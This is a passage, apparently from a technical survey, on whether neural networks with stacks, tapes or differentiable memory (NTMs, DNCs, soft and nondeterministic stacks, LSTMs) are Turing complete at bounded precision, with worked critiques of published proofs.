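Mali and colleagues claim a stronger result with fewer neurons. They state that their neural state Turing machine (NSTM) can simulate any Turing machine "in real-time" using 13 neurons with bounded precision and third-order weights. An ordinary weight multiplies the value of one neuron, while a third-order weight multiplies the product of three values, here those of a state neuron, a read neuron and an input neuron. This lets the network respond to a combination of state and symbol without the separate entry neuron that Chung and Siegelmann use.

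The proof represents the machine's configuration as a table with four indices, called a fourth-order tensor. The entry s(i, j, k, l) is 1 if cell i contains symbol j, the machine is in state k and the head is on cell l. Otherwise it is 0. Another tensor encodes the rules and turns each configuration into the next.

Two of the four indices, i and l, run over the cells of the tape. A machine with a tape of 1,000 cells, four symbols and seven states, including the halting state that Mali and colleagues add, has a configuration with 1,000 × 4 × 7 × 1,000 = 28 million entries. Doubling the length of the tape quadruples this number. The rule tensor, written out in full, links every entry of one configuration to every entry of the next, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Every number in the tensors is 0 or 1, but the tensors grow without bound as the tape gets longer.

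The proof therefore supports one of two weaker claims. With tensors of a fixed size, the network simulates a space-bounded Turing machine. With tensors that grow or are infinite from the start, it can have an unlimited tape, but then it has an unlimited number of stored values and weights. The same rules apply at every cell, so a short description could generate all the weights, but this would not reduce the storage to 13 neurons. If 13 neurons of 32 bits each held the whole configuration, their 416 bits would be enough, by the counting argument, for at most 202 cells of the small universal machine's tape.

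The corollary does not list the 13 neurons or specify how they store a tape of unlimited length. Another corollary, for a network with 12 neurons, no recurrence and 25th-order weights, uses the same indices and omits the same details.

Mali and colleagues use "real time" to mean that the network keeps pace with the Turing machine it simulates. No network can run every Turing machine in real time in the usual sense, because many computations take far longer than reading the input. Their own corollary gives a running time of O(T⁶), the same as Chung and Siegelmann's 54-neuron network.

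They also misreport the 54-neuron result. In their introduction, they give its running time as O(T⁴) and dismiss it as unrealistic because it assumes "unbounded-time". In Chung and Siegelmann's theorem, T³ means applying the network's update three times. Mali and colleagues may have mistaken this exponent for part of a running time, since they explain T as the network's mapping. Chung and Siegelmann's actual bounds for simulating a T-step computation are 3T steps for a network built for one particular machine and O(T⁶) for the universal network. Apart from this slowdown, neither network needs more time than the computation it simulates.

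Mali and colleagues also call the NSTM "Turing equivalent", which under their nonstandard definitions is a much stronger property than Turing completeness. In the usual terminology, two systems are equivalent if each can simulate the other. Theorem 2 shows that a network with growing stacks can simulate every Turing machine, and a Turing machine can also simulate the network. The label therefore does not mean that the NSTM has more computing power. Mali and colleagues say that an earlier network, from *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2020), simulates Turing machines in real time with two stacks, a design that makes the location of the tape explicit.

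### Adding rows to a differentiable neural computer

Graves and colleagues suggested enlarging the DNC's memory during a run by adding rows whenever the usage of the least-used row passes a threshold. The DNC already computes these usages, so the rule would need no new control signal. Graves and colleagues did not specify the threshold or test the rule.

The rule suits the allocation formula well. Suppose four rows have usages 1, 0.95, 1 and 1. The allocation weighting sums to only 0.05, so a write to newly allocated space would have a twentieth of its full strength. If the memory gains a row with usage 0, that row comes first on the free list and receives a weight of 1, and the old rows receive 0. If the new row starts without temporal links, the order of the old data also stays intact.

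Content search is more vulnerable to memory growth because every row receives a share of the content weighting, even if it matches the key poorly. Suppose one row matches the key exactly, the others have a similarity of 0 and the key strength is 10. The matching row receives 98.9% of the weighting in a memory of 256 rows, 50% in one of about 22,000 rows and 2.2% in one of a million rows. To keep its share constant, the key strength must either grow with the logarithm of the number of rows or be so high that the computer rounds the shares of all the other rows to 0.

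Content search alone also cannot give the network an unlimited number of addresses, because rows of fixed width and precision can hold only finitely many different keys.

### What a proof for growing memory would need

A proof that an NTM or DNC with growing memory is Turing complete at bounded precision must use the design's own reading and writing formulas. It must also use one set of weights and a fixed number of digits for all computations. The table lists the main requirements.

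| Requirement | Growing NTM | Growing DNC |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for adding rows | Would need a new rule, such as adding a row when the head reaches the last one | Graves and colleagues' usage threshold |
| New rows preserve the order of old data | True if the tape never crosses the join between the last row and the first | True if new rows start without links |
| New rows do not disturb searches | True if the head uses only shifts | True if the head uses only links, or if rounding removes poor matches |
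| Access stays exact for any number of steps | Requires gates and shifts of exactly 0 or 1 | Requires gates and read modes of exactly 0 or 1 |
| No address gains digits as the memory grows | True for shifts | True for allocation and links |

The controller must also carry out a finite table of rules exactly and keep running after the input ends. Exactness matters because small errors in reads and writes can accumulate over a long computation.

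The NTM's ring causes a problem when the memory grows if the tape crosses the join between the last row and row 0. In a memory with four rows, a head that moves back one row from row 0 arrives at row 3. If the memory then gains row 4, this blank row lies between row 0 and the data in row 3, so the same move arrives at the blank row instead. A proof can avoid this by using a Turing machine whose tape starts at row 0 and is unlimited only to the right. Such machines are as powerful as those with a tape unlimited in both directions, because each cell can store a pair of symbols, one from each side of the original tape. If the memory gains a row whenever the head reaches the last one, the head never wraps around. The shift method that works for an NTM with a fixed number of rows could then continue without limit.

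A DNC can simulate a queue more easily than a tape. Rewriting a row deletes its temporal links, which makes a tape difficult to maintain, but a queue never has to change a stored symbol. The controller can add a symbol by writing it to a newly allocated row, which the DNC automatically links to the previously written row. The controller can remove the front symbol by moving a read head along the forward link. It needs only one content search, at the start, to find the first row.

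The read modes do not allow a head to stay on its row, so a head that has to wait while the controller adds symbols must move forward one row and then back. The controller should also free a row only when the head moves on and the controller writes nothing in the same step. Otherwise, the DNC might reuse the row immediately and delete the link before the head follows it. With these precautions and exact rounding, the links would implement an unlimited queue, which is enough for Turing completeness.

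No full proof of this kind appears to have been published for either design. The exact algorithms in Leon's network use a fixed, finite set of addresses, and its controller outputs each address as a number that would need more digits as the memory grew.

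## Proofs about whether soft memory stays accurate

The growing stacks in Chung and Siegelmann's proof push a whole block, pop a whole block, or do nothing. A network trained by gradient descent needs soft operations, whose strengths usually come from a sigmoid and never reach exactly 0 or 1. One slightly incomplete push does little harm, but a Turing machine may run for any number of steps. If every operation adds a small error that nothing removes, a long enough computation will read a wrong symbol. A proof for soft memory therefore has to show that the total error stays below a fixed limit however long the network runs.

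### Two soft stacks that accumulate errors

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, give every item on a stack a strength between 0 and 1. The stored vectors never change, and pushes and pops affect only the strengths. At step t, the controller outputs a vector vₜ, a push strength dₜ and a pop strength uₜ. The pop removes a total strength of uₜ, starting at the top:

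sₜ(i) = max(0, sₜ₋₁(i) − max(0, uₜ − Σⱼ sₜ₋₁(j))),

where the sum covers the items above i. The new item then joins the top with strength dₜ. A read also starts at the top and collects items until their strengths add up to 1:

rₜ = Σᵢ min(sₜ(i), max(0, 1 − Σⱼ sₜ(j))) vᵢ.

For example, if the network pushes *a* with strength 0.8 and then *b* with strength 0.9, a read returns 0.9*b* + 0.1*a*. A pop of 0.3 lowers *b*'s strength to 0.6, and the next read returns 0.6*b* + 0.4*a*.

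A pop that does not exactly match its push leaves a permanent change. *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* gives the example of pushing a symbol with strength 0.98 and popping with strength 0.97, which leaves 0.01 behind. After 100 rounds the remainders add up to 1, and a read returns only that symbol, although the network popped it after every push. If the strengths are swapped, each round removes 0.01 of the item underneath, which is gone after 100 rounds.

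Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, use a superposition instead. Their new stack is a weighted average of two stacks, one after a full push and one after a full pop. Each place holds one number, with place 0 at the top:

sₜ(0) = a₊ σ(D hₜ) + a₋ sₜ₋₁(1),

sₜ(i) = a₊ sₜ₋₁(i − 1) + a₋ sₜ₋₁(i + 1).

Here σ is the sigmoid, D is a list of trained weights, and the push weight a₊ and the pop weight a₋ sum to 1. An optional third action leaves the stack unchanged.

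In this design, errors spread through the whole stack. Suppose every intended action has a weight of 0.99 and the opposite action has 0.01. After 100 pushes and 100 pops, a position well below the top should contain its original value again, but that value makes up only about 31% of its content. The rest comes from positions two, four or more steps away. Grefenstette and colleagues criticise the design for this mixing, which they say compresses the stored information and so loses the unlimited memory of a true stack.

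Joulin and Mikolov acknowledge that small imprecisions cause problems on very long sequences, and they round the actions to exact pushes and pops after training. On one counting task, rounding raised the share of sequence lengths that the network predicted correctly from 43.3% to 100%. In an example with rounding, one stack stored the values 0.01, 0.18, 0.32, 0.40, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.57 and returned them in reverse order with no visible change.

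### A stack that removes its errors

Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, keep the superposition but correct the stack after every step. They store each symbol as a list of numbers with a single 1 and otherwise 0s, and an empty place as all 0s. The correct value of every stored number is therefore 0 or 1, and a steep sigmoid can push a slightly wrong number back towards it:

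h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Hx)),

Kᵢ′ = h(p₊ Kᵢ₋₁ + p₋ Kᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p₊ − p₋) Kᵢ − ½).

Kᵢ is the list of numbers in place i, and the sigmoid acts on each number separately. The weights p₊ and p₋ control pushing and popping, and the remaining weight leaves the stack unchanged. At the top, the new symbol C replaces Kᵢ₋₁. The constant H, called the sensitivity, sets how steeply the sigmoid rises around the threshold of ½.

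With H = 20, the push of 0.98 and pop of 0.97 no longer cause a drift. After the pop, the mixture still contains 0.03 of the old symbol, but the sigmoid reduces this to about 0.00008. The next round starts from this error and ends with practically the same one, so the error does not build up over 100 rounds.

The stability proof compares the soft stack with an exact stack that goes through the same operations. Suppose that every stored number, the new symbol and both weights are within ε of their exact values. The product of a weight and a stored number can then be wrong by 2ε, because each factor contributes at most ε. The push and pop terms together contribute at most 4ε. The third term contributes at most 3ε because it depends on two weights and a stored number. The mixture is therefore within 7ε of the exact result. If ε is below 1/14, this is less than ½, so every number is still on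 the correct side of the threshold, and a large enough H brings it back to within ε. Solving for H gives

H ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε) / (½ − 7ε),

or about 10.7 for ε = 0.01.

The controller's state is also a list with a single 1, and it passes through the same sigmoid. Stogin and colleagues show that if the state and the stack are within ε at one step, they are within ε at the next. Since the error starts at 0, it follows by induction that the network stays within ε of the pushdown automaton it simulates, for input of any length.

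The published proof incorrectly assumes that the errors in p₊, p₋ and C are also at most ε. The network computes these quantities as sums of products of state numbers and stack readings, without a sigmoid, so their errors can reach about 9ε for a machine with six states and four symbols. The theorem still holds because choosing a smaller ε makes up for the larger multiple. A direct calculation for this machine shows that H = 20 is enough to keep every stored number within 0.001 of its exact value.

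The correction works only for errors that stay below the threshold. If a rare disturbance moves a number from 0 to 0.6, the sigmoid turns it into a 1 and then preserves the wrong symbol as reliably as the right one. The stack also cannot hold graded values such as the 0.18 and 0.32 in Joulin and Mikolov's example, because the sigmoid would turn them into numbers close to 0.

Stability also makes training harder. The sigmoid removes errors because it is almost flat near its ends, but gradient descent relies on a slope. With H = 20, the slope at a correct 0 or 1 is about 0.0009, so a gradient passed back through two such steps shrinks by a factor of more than a million. The designers made the stack differentiable, but their theorem concerns weights they derive from the automaton's rules, not weights found by training.

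### A stable tape and the claim of seven neurons

*A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* extends the result from one stack to a tape. Stogin, Mali and Giles published it in a journal in 2024 under the longer title *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine with finite precision and time*. They divide the tape into a right stack K, which includes the symbol under the head, and a left stack L. If π(p₊, p₋, C) denotes the soft stack operation, the new stacks are

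K′ = π(p₊, p₋, L₀) K,

L′ = π(p₋, p₊, C) L.

Here L₀ is the top symbol of L, and C is the symbol that the machine writes as the head moves right. Both stacks use the sigmoid correction, so the same induction shows that the network stays within ε of the Turing machine for any number of steps.

The paper concludes that six state neurons and one output neuron can simulate any Turing machine, because a universal machine with six states and four symbols exists. But these seven neurons do not include the tape, which is stored on two stacks. The 2020 paper says in a footnote that its stack memory "lies on additional neurons". Each place on the stacks has four numbers, which the network updates with a sigmoid, as it does the state neurons. A tape with 1,000 cells therefore needs about 4,000 numbers in addition to the seven neurons.

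In the theorem, "bounded" refers to the number of state neurons and the digits in each number. The size of the memory is not bounded, so the theorem does not conflict with the counting argument. Bounded precision is plausible because the sigmoid can absorb small rounding errors along with the other errors.

The stacks can grow much longer than the tape they represent, because each stack gains a place whenever its push weight is above 0, and a soft weight is hardly ever exactly 0. A machine that runs for a million steps on ten cells could end up with about a million places on each stack, nearly all of them almost empty. The formula updates every place at every step, so the computation per step also grows. A rule that deletes almost empty places at the bottom would avoid this, but the paper does not include one.

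The count of six states is also doubtful, because the tape operation writes a symbol only when the head moves right. To write a symbol and move left, the network has to write while moving right and then move left twice, and it needs extra states to track these moves. Six states are enough only for a universal machine that never writes and moves left in the same step. The extra states would increase the number of neurons but would not affect Turing completeness.

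The stated running time of O(t²) also appears to be wrong, because it conflicts with the O(T⁶) that Mali and colleagues later give for the same universal machine.

### Content search in a large memory

*A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* also states that NTMs and DNCs have stability problems, but it does not analyse their formulas. The calculations here test that claim for the NTM. They are derived from the formulas in *Neural Turing Machines* and are not published theorems.

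In a content search, a row gets the largest possible share if it matches the key exactly and every other row points in the opposite direction. With key strength β and N rows, this share is

e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + N − 1).

To give the matching row a share of 0.99, β must be at least ½ ln(99(N − 1)). If the other rows are at right angles to the key, which is more realistic when the memory holds varied data, this minimum doubles.

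| Rows | Largest possible share at β = 5 | β for a share of 0.99, other rows opposite | β for a share of 0.99, other rows at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.994 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

Each doubling of N adds only about 0.35 to the required key strength β in the best case and 0.69 in the more realistic one. But an LSTM controller's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so once its weights are fixed, there is a limit to how large it can make β. In exact arithmetic, its content search must therefore fail in a large enough memory.

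Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a more general result about softmax, the function that turns match scores into shares. If all scores stay within a fixed range, every item's share shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of items. They also trained a small network to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but spread its weight more and more evenly as the sets grew larger.

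Rounding can prevent this dilution. In the 32-bit format, e⁻¹⁰⁴ rounds to 0, so a key strength of β = 104 is enough to prevent it if one row matches the key perfectly and the others are at right angles to it. But a high key strength only helps if the right row is the best match. Veličković and colleagues warn that making a trained softmax completely sharp can lower accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

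The gap between scores can also be much smaller than in the table. Csordás and Schmidhuber point out that a DNC compares the key with a whole row, including the data it is trying to retrieve. Suppose each row has 20 numbers, all 1 or −1, one of which is a tag, and the key specifies only the tag. The similarity is then 0.22 for rows with the right tag and −0.22 for the others, instead of 1 and −1. If only one of 128 rows has the right tag, β has to be about 21 instead of 4.7 to give that row a share of 0.99. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller output a mask that hides the irrelevant numbers in both the key and the rows, which restores the full gap.

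### Blur and sharpening

Shifts do not depend on the size of the memory, but they can blur a head's position. Suppose a head should stay on its row but uses the example shift from *Neural Turing Machines*, which gives a share of 0.8 to staying and 0.1 to each neighboring row. Sharpening with γ = 2 then raises the correct row's share to 0.64/0.66, or about 0.97. If the controller repeats the same imperfect shift, the correct row's share changes as follows.

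| Steps | Without sharpening | With γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Without sharpening, the focus keeps spreading. With sharpening at γ = 2, it settles at about 0.96, because each sharpening removes as much blur as the next shift adds. Small disturbances also shrink to less than a third of their size at each step. Sharpening therefore keeps errors in the head's position from building up, as the sigmoid does in the soft stack.

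However, sharpening strengthens whichever row has the most weight, even if it is the wrong one. Suppose a head should move forward one row at every step, but puts only 0.6 of its shift on moving and 0.4 on staying. With γ = 2, the correct row has a weight of 0.69 after one step. After two steps, the correct row has 0.43 and the row behind it has 0.53, so most of the weight is now on the wrong row. To keep up indefinitely with γ = 2, the head must put at least 0.8 of its shift on moving, if the rest is on staying.

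The contents of the memory can degrade even when the focus is stable. At a focus of 0.96, each neighbouring row has a share of about 0.02, so a write that fully erases its target also replaces about 2% of each neighbour's content with part of the new symbol. After about 35 such writes to the same row, each neighbour has lost half of its original content. With γ = 5, losing half takes about 23,000 writes. The NTM has no formula that pushes stored numbers back to 0 or 1. Its controller could restore a row by reading it, identifying the nearest symbol and rewriting it, but only if the head returns before the row becomes unreadable.

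The charge of instability is therefore partly right. For any fixed γ, in exact arithmetic, the imperfect shifts in the example eventually destroy neighbouring data if the head writes often enough without returning to it. But an NTM can keep its head in position indefinitely, and rounding can make its writes exact. With γ = 46, the 32-bit format rounds 0.1^γ to 0, so the neighbours in the example get no share of the write and their contents stay intact. The formulas do not rule out stability for well-chosen weights, though they do not guarantee it for all weights.

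The original DNC has no sharpening step for its temporal links. Csordás and Schmidhuber explain that each imprecise write adds noise to the link matrix, and that following several links in a row multiplies the blur. If each link passes on 95% of the focus correctly, only about 36% remains on the right path after 20 links. In a trained DNC with their improved method for freeing rows, they found that the forward links became more blurred with each repetition and that the network used content search instead. They added a sharpening step of the same form as the NTM's, in which the controller chooses the power. This step greatly reduces the blur along a chain of reads but does not remove the noise already in the matrix.

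### Turing completeness "under bounded error"

*Neural Field Turing Machine* (Malhotra and Seghouani, 2025 workshop paper) replaces the memory rows of an NTM with a field, which has a value at every point of a continuous space. A head reads and changes only the part of the field within a fixed distance of its position. The controller has no memory of its own, so the whole state of the computation is in the field and the head positions.

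Malhotra and Seghouani claim that this design is Turing complete under bounded error. Their proof uses Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and all cells change at the same time. A cell becomes 0 if the old values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour were 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is Turing complete. Malhotra and Seghouani's proof samples the field at points a distance Δ apart, treats each sample as a cell, and moves the head along the row to apply the rule at each point. They state that the result matches Rule 110 up to an error proportional to Δ.

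The proof is only a few lines long and does not show that this error stays bounded over many steps. It includes no sigmoid or rounding to pull each value back to 0 or 1, so the errors could accumulate as they do in the first two soft stacks.

The order of the updates also causes a problem. In the row 0011, the second cell has the neighbourhood 001 and becomes 1. The third cell should use its old neighbourhood, 011, and stay 1. But a head moving from left to right has already overwritten the second cell, so it reads 111 and changes the third cell to 0. The field could avoid this by storing old and new values separately, which its definition allows but the proof leaves out.

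The size of the field is a more basic obstacle. Malhotra and Seghouani require that a finite list of parameters encode the field. If the length of this list and the number of digits in each parameter are both fixed, the counting argument rules out Turing completeness.

In their experiment, a small network learned Rule 110 and reproduced its behaviour for 100 steps, longer than the sequences it was trained on. This version updated all the cells at once, which avoided the problem with the order of updates, and rounded each new value to 0 or 1, which kept small errors from accumulating.

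## Proofs that limit computing time

A stable memory lets a network run for as long as it needs, but trained networks are rarely given unlimited time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that Siegelmann and Sontag's network reads its whole input before it starts to compute, then takes an unlimited number of steps. In language processing, a recurrent network normally takes one step per symbol, and a classifier with a fixed running time turns the final state into an answer.

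If precision is bounded, this limit rules out Turing completeness even when the memory can grow. A network that adds at most a fixed number of memory cells per input symbol has memory at most proportional to the input's length. It can therefore recognise only context-sensitive languages, as Weiss and colleagues note for Turing machines under the same restriction.

### What extra steps make possible

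Counter machines can do much less without the extra steps. Weiss and colleagues recall that two counters are enough for Turing completeness if time is unlimited. In real time, no fixed number of counters is enough to recognise marked palindromes such as 1011x1101, where the part after the x is the first part reversed.

With unlimited time, a machine can store the first part as a binary number. It sets one counter to 1 and, for each symbol, doubles the count and adds the symbol. For 1011, the count goes from 1 to 3, 6, 13 and 27. The machine doubles the count by repeatedly subtracting 1 from this counter and adding 2 to the other. After the x, it halves the number at each symbol and compares the remainder with that symbol. Repeatedly halving 27 gives the remainders 1, 1, 0 and 1, which match the second part.

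This method is extremely slow because twenty symbols produce a count of more than a million, and the machine can only change a counter by a small fixed amount per step. In real time, with changes of at most 1 per symbol, two counters can reach at most 41² = 1,681 combinations of values after 20 symbols. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of that length, so a machine with fewer than 624 states cannot distinguish all of them. Machines with more states fail in the same way on longer strings.

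### Adaptive computation time

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) proposed a way for a network to learn how many steps to take for each symbol. After each step, an extra sigmoid unit outputs a halting value between 0 and 1. The network keeps processing the same symbol until these values add up to at least 0.99.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network stops there. It gives the first two steps weights of 0.3 and 0.5 and the last step the remaining 0.2. Its new state and output are the weighted averages over the three steps. Training adds a penalty to the error, proportional to the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. Without this penalty, the network would tend to compute for as long as possible, because doing so delays its errors.

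Graves tested the method on parity, with up to 64 ones and minus ones presented all at once. A network limited to one step was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a small enough penalty, the mean error fell below 5%.

For an NTM, Graves treats the memory as part of the state, so the averaging applies to the memory too. In the example, a number that was 0 after the first two steps and 1 after the third would end up as 0.2. Graves expects training to concentrate the weight on a single step, which would avoid mixing values from different steps.

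Adaptive computation time does not by itself remove the limit. Most of Graves's experiments allowed at most 100 steps per symbol, which still counts as real time because the maximum is fixed. Even without a set maximum, a network with bounded activity can take only a limited number of steps per symbol in exact arithmetic. If the input to its halting unit never falls below −10, each halting value is at least 0.000045, so the total reaches the stopping threshold of 0.99 within about 22,000 steps. An unlimited computation would need halting values that round to exactly 0, or a different stopping rule.

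### Which recurrent networks can count

Weiss and colleagues compared common recurrent networks under finite precision and real time, and found that an LSTM can count but a gated recurrent unit (GRU) cannot. The two designs are similar, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. An LSTM updates each number in its memory cell by

cₜ = f cₜ₋₁ + i c̃,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the cell can go up or down by 1 at every symbol. A GRU uses

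hₜ = z hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) h̃,

where one gate z sets both shares. The result is an average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. A simple recurrent network that squashes its values into the same range cannot count without limit either. One that only replaces negative values with 0 can do so with two numbers, which record the increases and the decreases.

A counter with a fixed number of digits eventually stops increasing. In the 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the number unchanged. If "finite precision" means a strictly fixed number of digits, the counting argument makes an LSTM a finite automaton too. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) also proves the converse for simple recurrent networks, which can recognise every regular language. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn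 and colleagues, 2020) describes the setting of Weiss and colleagues as one in which precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. On that reading the results agree, and the LSTM's advantage holds for any input short enough for its counters.

### State complexity

William Merrill introduced state complexity, the number of different configurations a network can reach on inputs of length n. Its base-2 logarithm is the network's space in bits. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) uses this space measure to rank recurrent networks. It studies "saturated" networks, whose weights grow without limit so that every sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1, to exclude solutions that store information in fine gradations. The table also includes networks with a stack, which Merrill places in his survey.

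| Saturated network | Configurations after n symbols | Space in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, GRU | At most a fixed number | Constant |
| LSTM, quasi-recurrent network | Polynomial in n | Proportional to log n |
| Recurrent network with a stack | Exponential in n | Proportional to n |

After 1,000 symbols, for example, two counters can be in about four million combined states, which take 22 bits to record, while a stack of 0s and 1s can hold 1,000 bits.

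Networks with the same amount of space can differ in what they compute. A quasi-recurrent network, a faster relative of the LSTM, has the same space as an LSTM, but Merrill and colleagues prove that its state cannot represent some functions that an LSTM's state can. One of these takes a run of a's followed by b's and returns the number of a's minus the number of b's, or 0 if the b's outnumber the a's. An LSTM can stop counting down at 0 because its gates can depend on the count, whereas a quasi-recurrent network's gates depend only on the last few input symbols.

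The same caution applies to NTMs, because the measure does not show whether their heads can find and use all the rows of memory. Merrill and colleagues also proved their results only for saturated networks, although their experiments support the conjecture that ordinary trained networks follow a similar order.

### Brackets of limited depth

At strictly bounded precision, the useful question is how large a network must be. Hewitt and colleagues answer it for the language of correctly nested brackets of k kinds, with at most m open at any time. This language is regular, but an automaton needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. A network with one hidden unit per state would need about 10²⁰ units for 100,000 kinds of bracket nested up to three deep.

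Hewitt and colleagues instead arrange the hidden state as a stack with m places and encode each bracket in a number of units proportional to log k. Their LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, or 150 in this example, and a simple recurrent network needs twice as many. They also prove that no design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. By the counting argument, a network with p bits per unit needs at least m log₂ k / p units to distinguish the kᵐ sequences of m open brackets, so the example requires at least 50 bits in total.

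A small network can therefore handle shallow nesting in real time without external memory. Hewitt and colleagues consider this case relevant to human language, where clauses are rarely nested more than three deep. For deeper nesting, this construction needs more units and so more weights.

### How the rules of arithmetic affect the result

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) show in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that, even when the number of digits is fixed, what a network can do also depends on rounding, overflow and the order of operations. Their example is the diagonal state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that updates each number in its state separately, by multiplying it by one value and adding another.

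If the multipliers are never negative, such a network cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, and so cannot compute parity. With unsigned integers, it can count modulo any even number.

Parity requires the same update to turn a low value into a high one and the high one back into the low one. In floating-point arithmetic, an update that only multiplies by a nonnegative number, adds and rounds cannot do this, because these operations never reverse the order of two values. In unsigned arithmetic that wraps around, adding 1 to the largest value gives 0, so repeated additions can cycle. Nowak and colleagues write that an earlier proof of the floating-point limit by Sarrof and colleagues (2024) led other researchers to develop more expressive designs in 2025.

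### A stack that follows every guess

Ordinary soft stacks hold one version of their contents at a time, so at best they match a deterministic pushdown automaton. *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (DuSell and Chiang, 2020) introduced a stack that tracks all possible runs of a nondeterministic pushdown automaton at once.

Their example is the language of palindromes without a marker in the middle, such as 0110. The automaton pushes symbols during the first half and pops matching symbols during the second. Whenever the next symbol matches the top of the stack, it may guess that the second half has begun. The table lists the possible stacks, with the top on the right.

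| Input so far | Stack if still in the first half | Stack if in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None possible |
| 01 | 01 | None possible |
| 011 | 011 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0110 | Empty |

The empty stack in the last row shows that 0110 is a palindrome. Storing every run separately quickly becomes impossible. In DuSell and Chiang's design, an automaton with three states and three stack symbols has up to 21 choices at each step, so it can have about 10¹³² possible runs after 100 symbols.

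DuSell and Chiang adapted Bernard Lang's 1974 method, which stores all possible stacks in one graph. Each node records a time, a state and only the top symbol of the stack. An edge from a node with symbol x to a later node with symbol y means that some run has placed y directly on x and left x unchanged since. The symbols along each path from the starting node to a node for the current time form one possible stack, and stacks with the same lower part share edges.

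A push adds an edge from a node at the previous time step. To replace the top symbol z with y, where z lies on x, the method adds an edge from x to y. A pop joins two edges. If z lies on y and y lies on x, removing z leaves y on x, so the method adds an edge from x to a new node for y. In the example, the second 1 can pop the first 1, which lies on the 0, so the method adds an edge from the bottom of the stack to a new node for 0. The method never deletes edges, so the graph still contains the run that pushed the second 1 instead.

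To make the stack trainable, the controller outputs a weight for every possible transition at every step. The weight of a run is the product of its transition weights, and the weight γ of an edge is the sum over all the partial runs it represents. Leaving out states and symbols, a pop at time t contributes

γ(i → t) = Σₖ γ(i → k) γ(k → t − 1) Δₜ,

where Δₜ is the weight of the pop, and i and k are the times of the nodes for x and y. The stack then tells the controller what share of the total weight belongs to each possible top symbol. The whole calculation consists of sums, products and a division, so gradients can pass through it.

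### What the method costs

Edges connect pairs of time steps, so memory grows as n². A pop involves three time steps, i, k and t, so running time grows as n³. For |Q| states and |Γ| stack symbols, *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks* (2021) gives a running time of O(|Q|⁴|Γ|³n³) and memory of O(|Q|²|Γ|²n²). DuSell and Chiang later reduced the running time to O(|Q|³|Γ|³n² + |Q|³|Γ|²n³) by computing the product γ(k → t − 1) Δₜ once and reusing it.

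With three states, three stack symbols and 100 input symbols, the graph has 81 weights for each of about 5,000 pairs of times, or about 400,000 numbers. That is far fewer than the 10¹³² runs, but an ordinary stack needs only 100 places. Doubling the input's length quadruples the memory and, for long inputs, multiplies the time by about eight.

### All context-free languages and some others

The simulated automaton takes exactly one step per input symbol. DuSell (2023), in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, explains that steps that read no input could form loops, so there would be infinitely many runs to add up. Each step can only push one symbol, replace the top symbol or pop it. DuSell and Chiang (2022), in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, prove that the automaton can recognise every context-free language despite these limits.

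Their proof starts from a grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into strings. Sheila Greibach proved in 1965 that every context-free language has a grammar in which each expansion begins with an input symbol, so that the automaton never has to take a step without reading. But an expansion may require it to replace the top symbol and push others in the same step, which the design does not allow. DuSell and Chiang therefore combine rules so that longer expansions begin with two input symbols:

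A → a b B₁ … Bₚ.

The automaton replaces A with Bₚ as it reads a, then pushes the remaining symbols as it reads b. It pushes them all at once by treating a group of grammar symbols as one stack symbol. The controller gives weight 1 to every transition the automaton allows and 0 to all others.

The theorem holds in real time but not at bounded precision. It allows parameters to be infinite so that the controller can output weights of exactly 0. The share of accepting runs can also become extremely small. If only one of 2²⁰⁰ runs accepts, the share is about 10⁻⁶⁰, which the 32-bit format rounds to 0.

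The later version of the network can also recognise any language that is the intersection of finitely many context-free languages. One example is the language of strings made of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. One automaton can check that the a's match the b's, and another that the b's match the c's. The network's stack runs both. A guessing automaton accepts if any run succeeds, so on its own it would accept strings that pass either test. But the controller receives the automaton's state as well as the top symbol, so it can require both kinds of run to succeed.

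The controller can also change the transition weights in response to what the stack returns, which lets it coordinate the runs as if it had several stacks. Such a network learned in training to recognise a string repeated after a marker.

### Languages that take longer than real time

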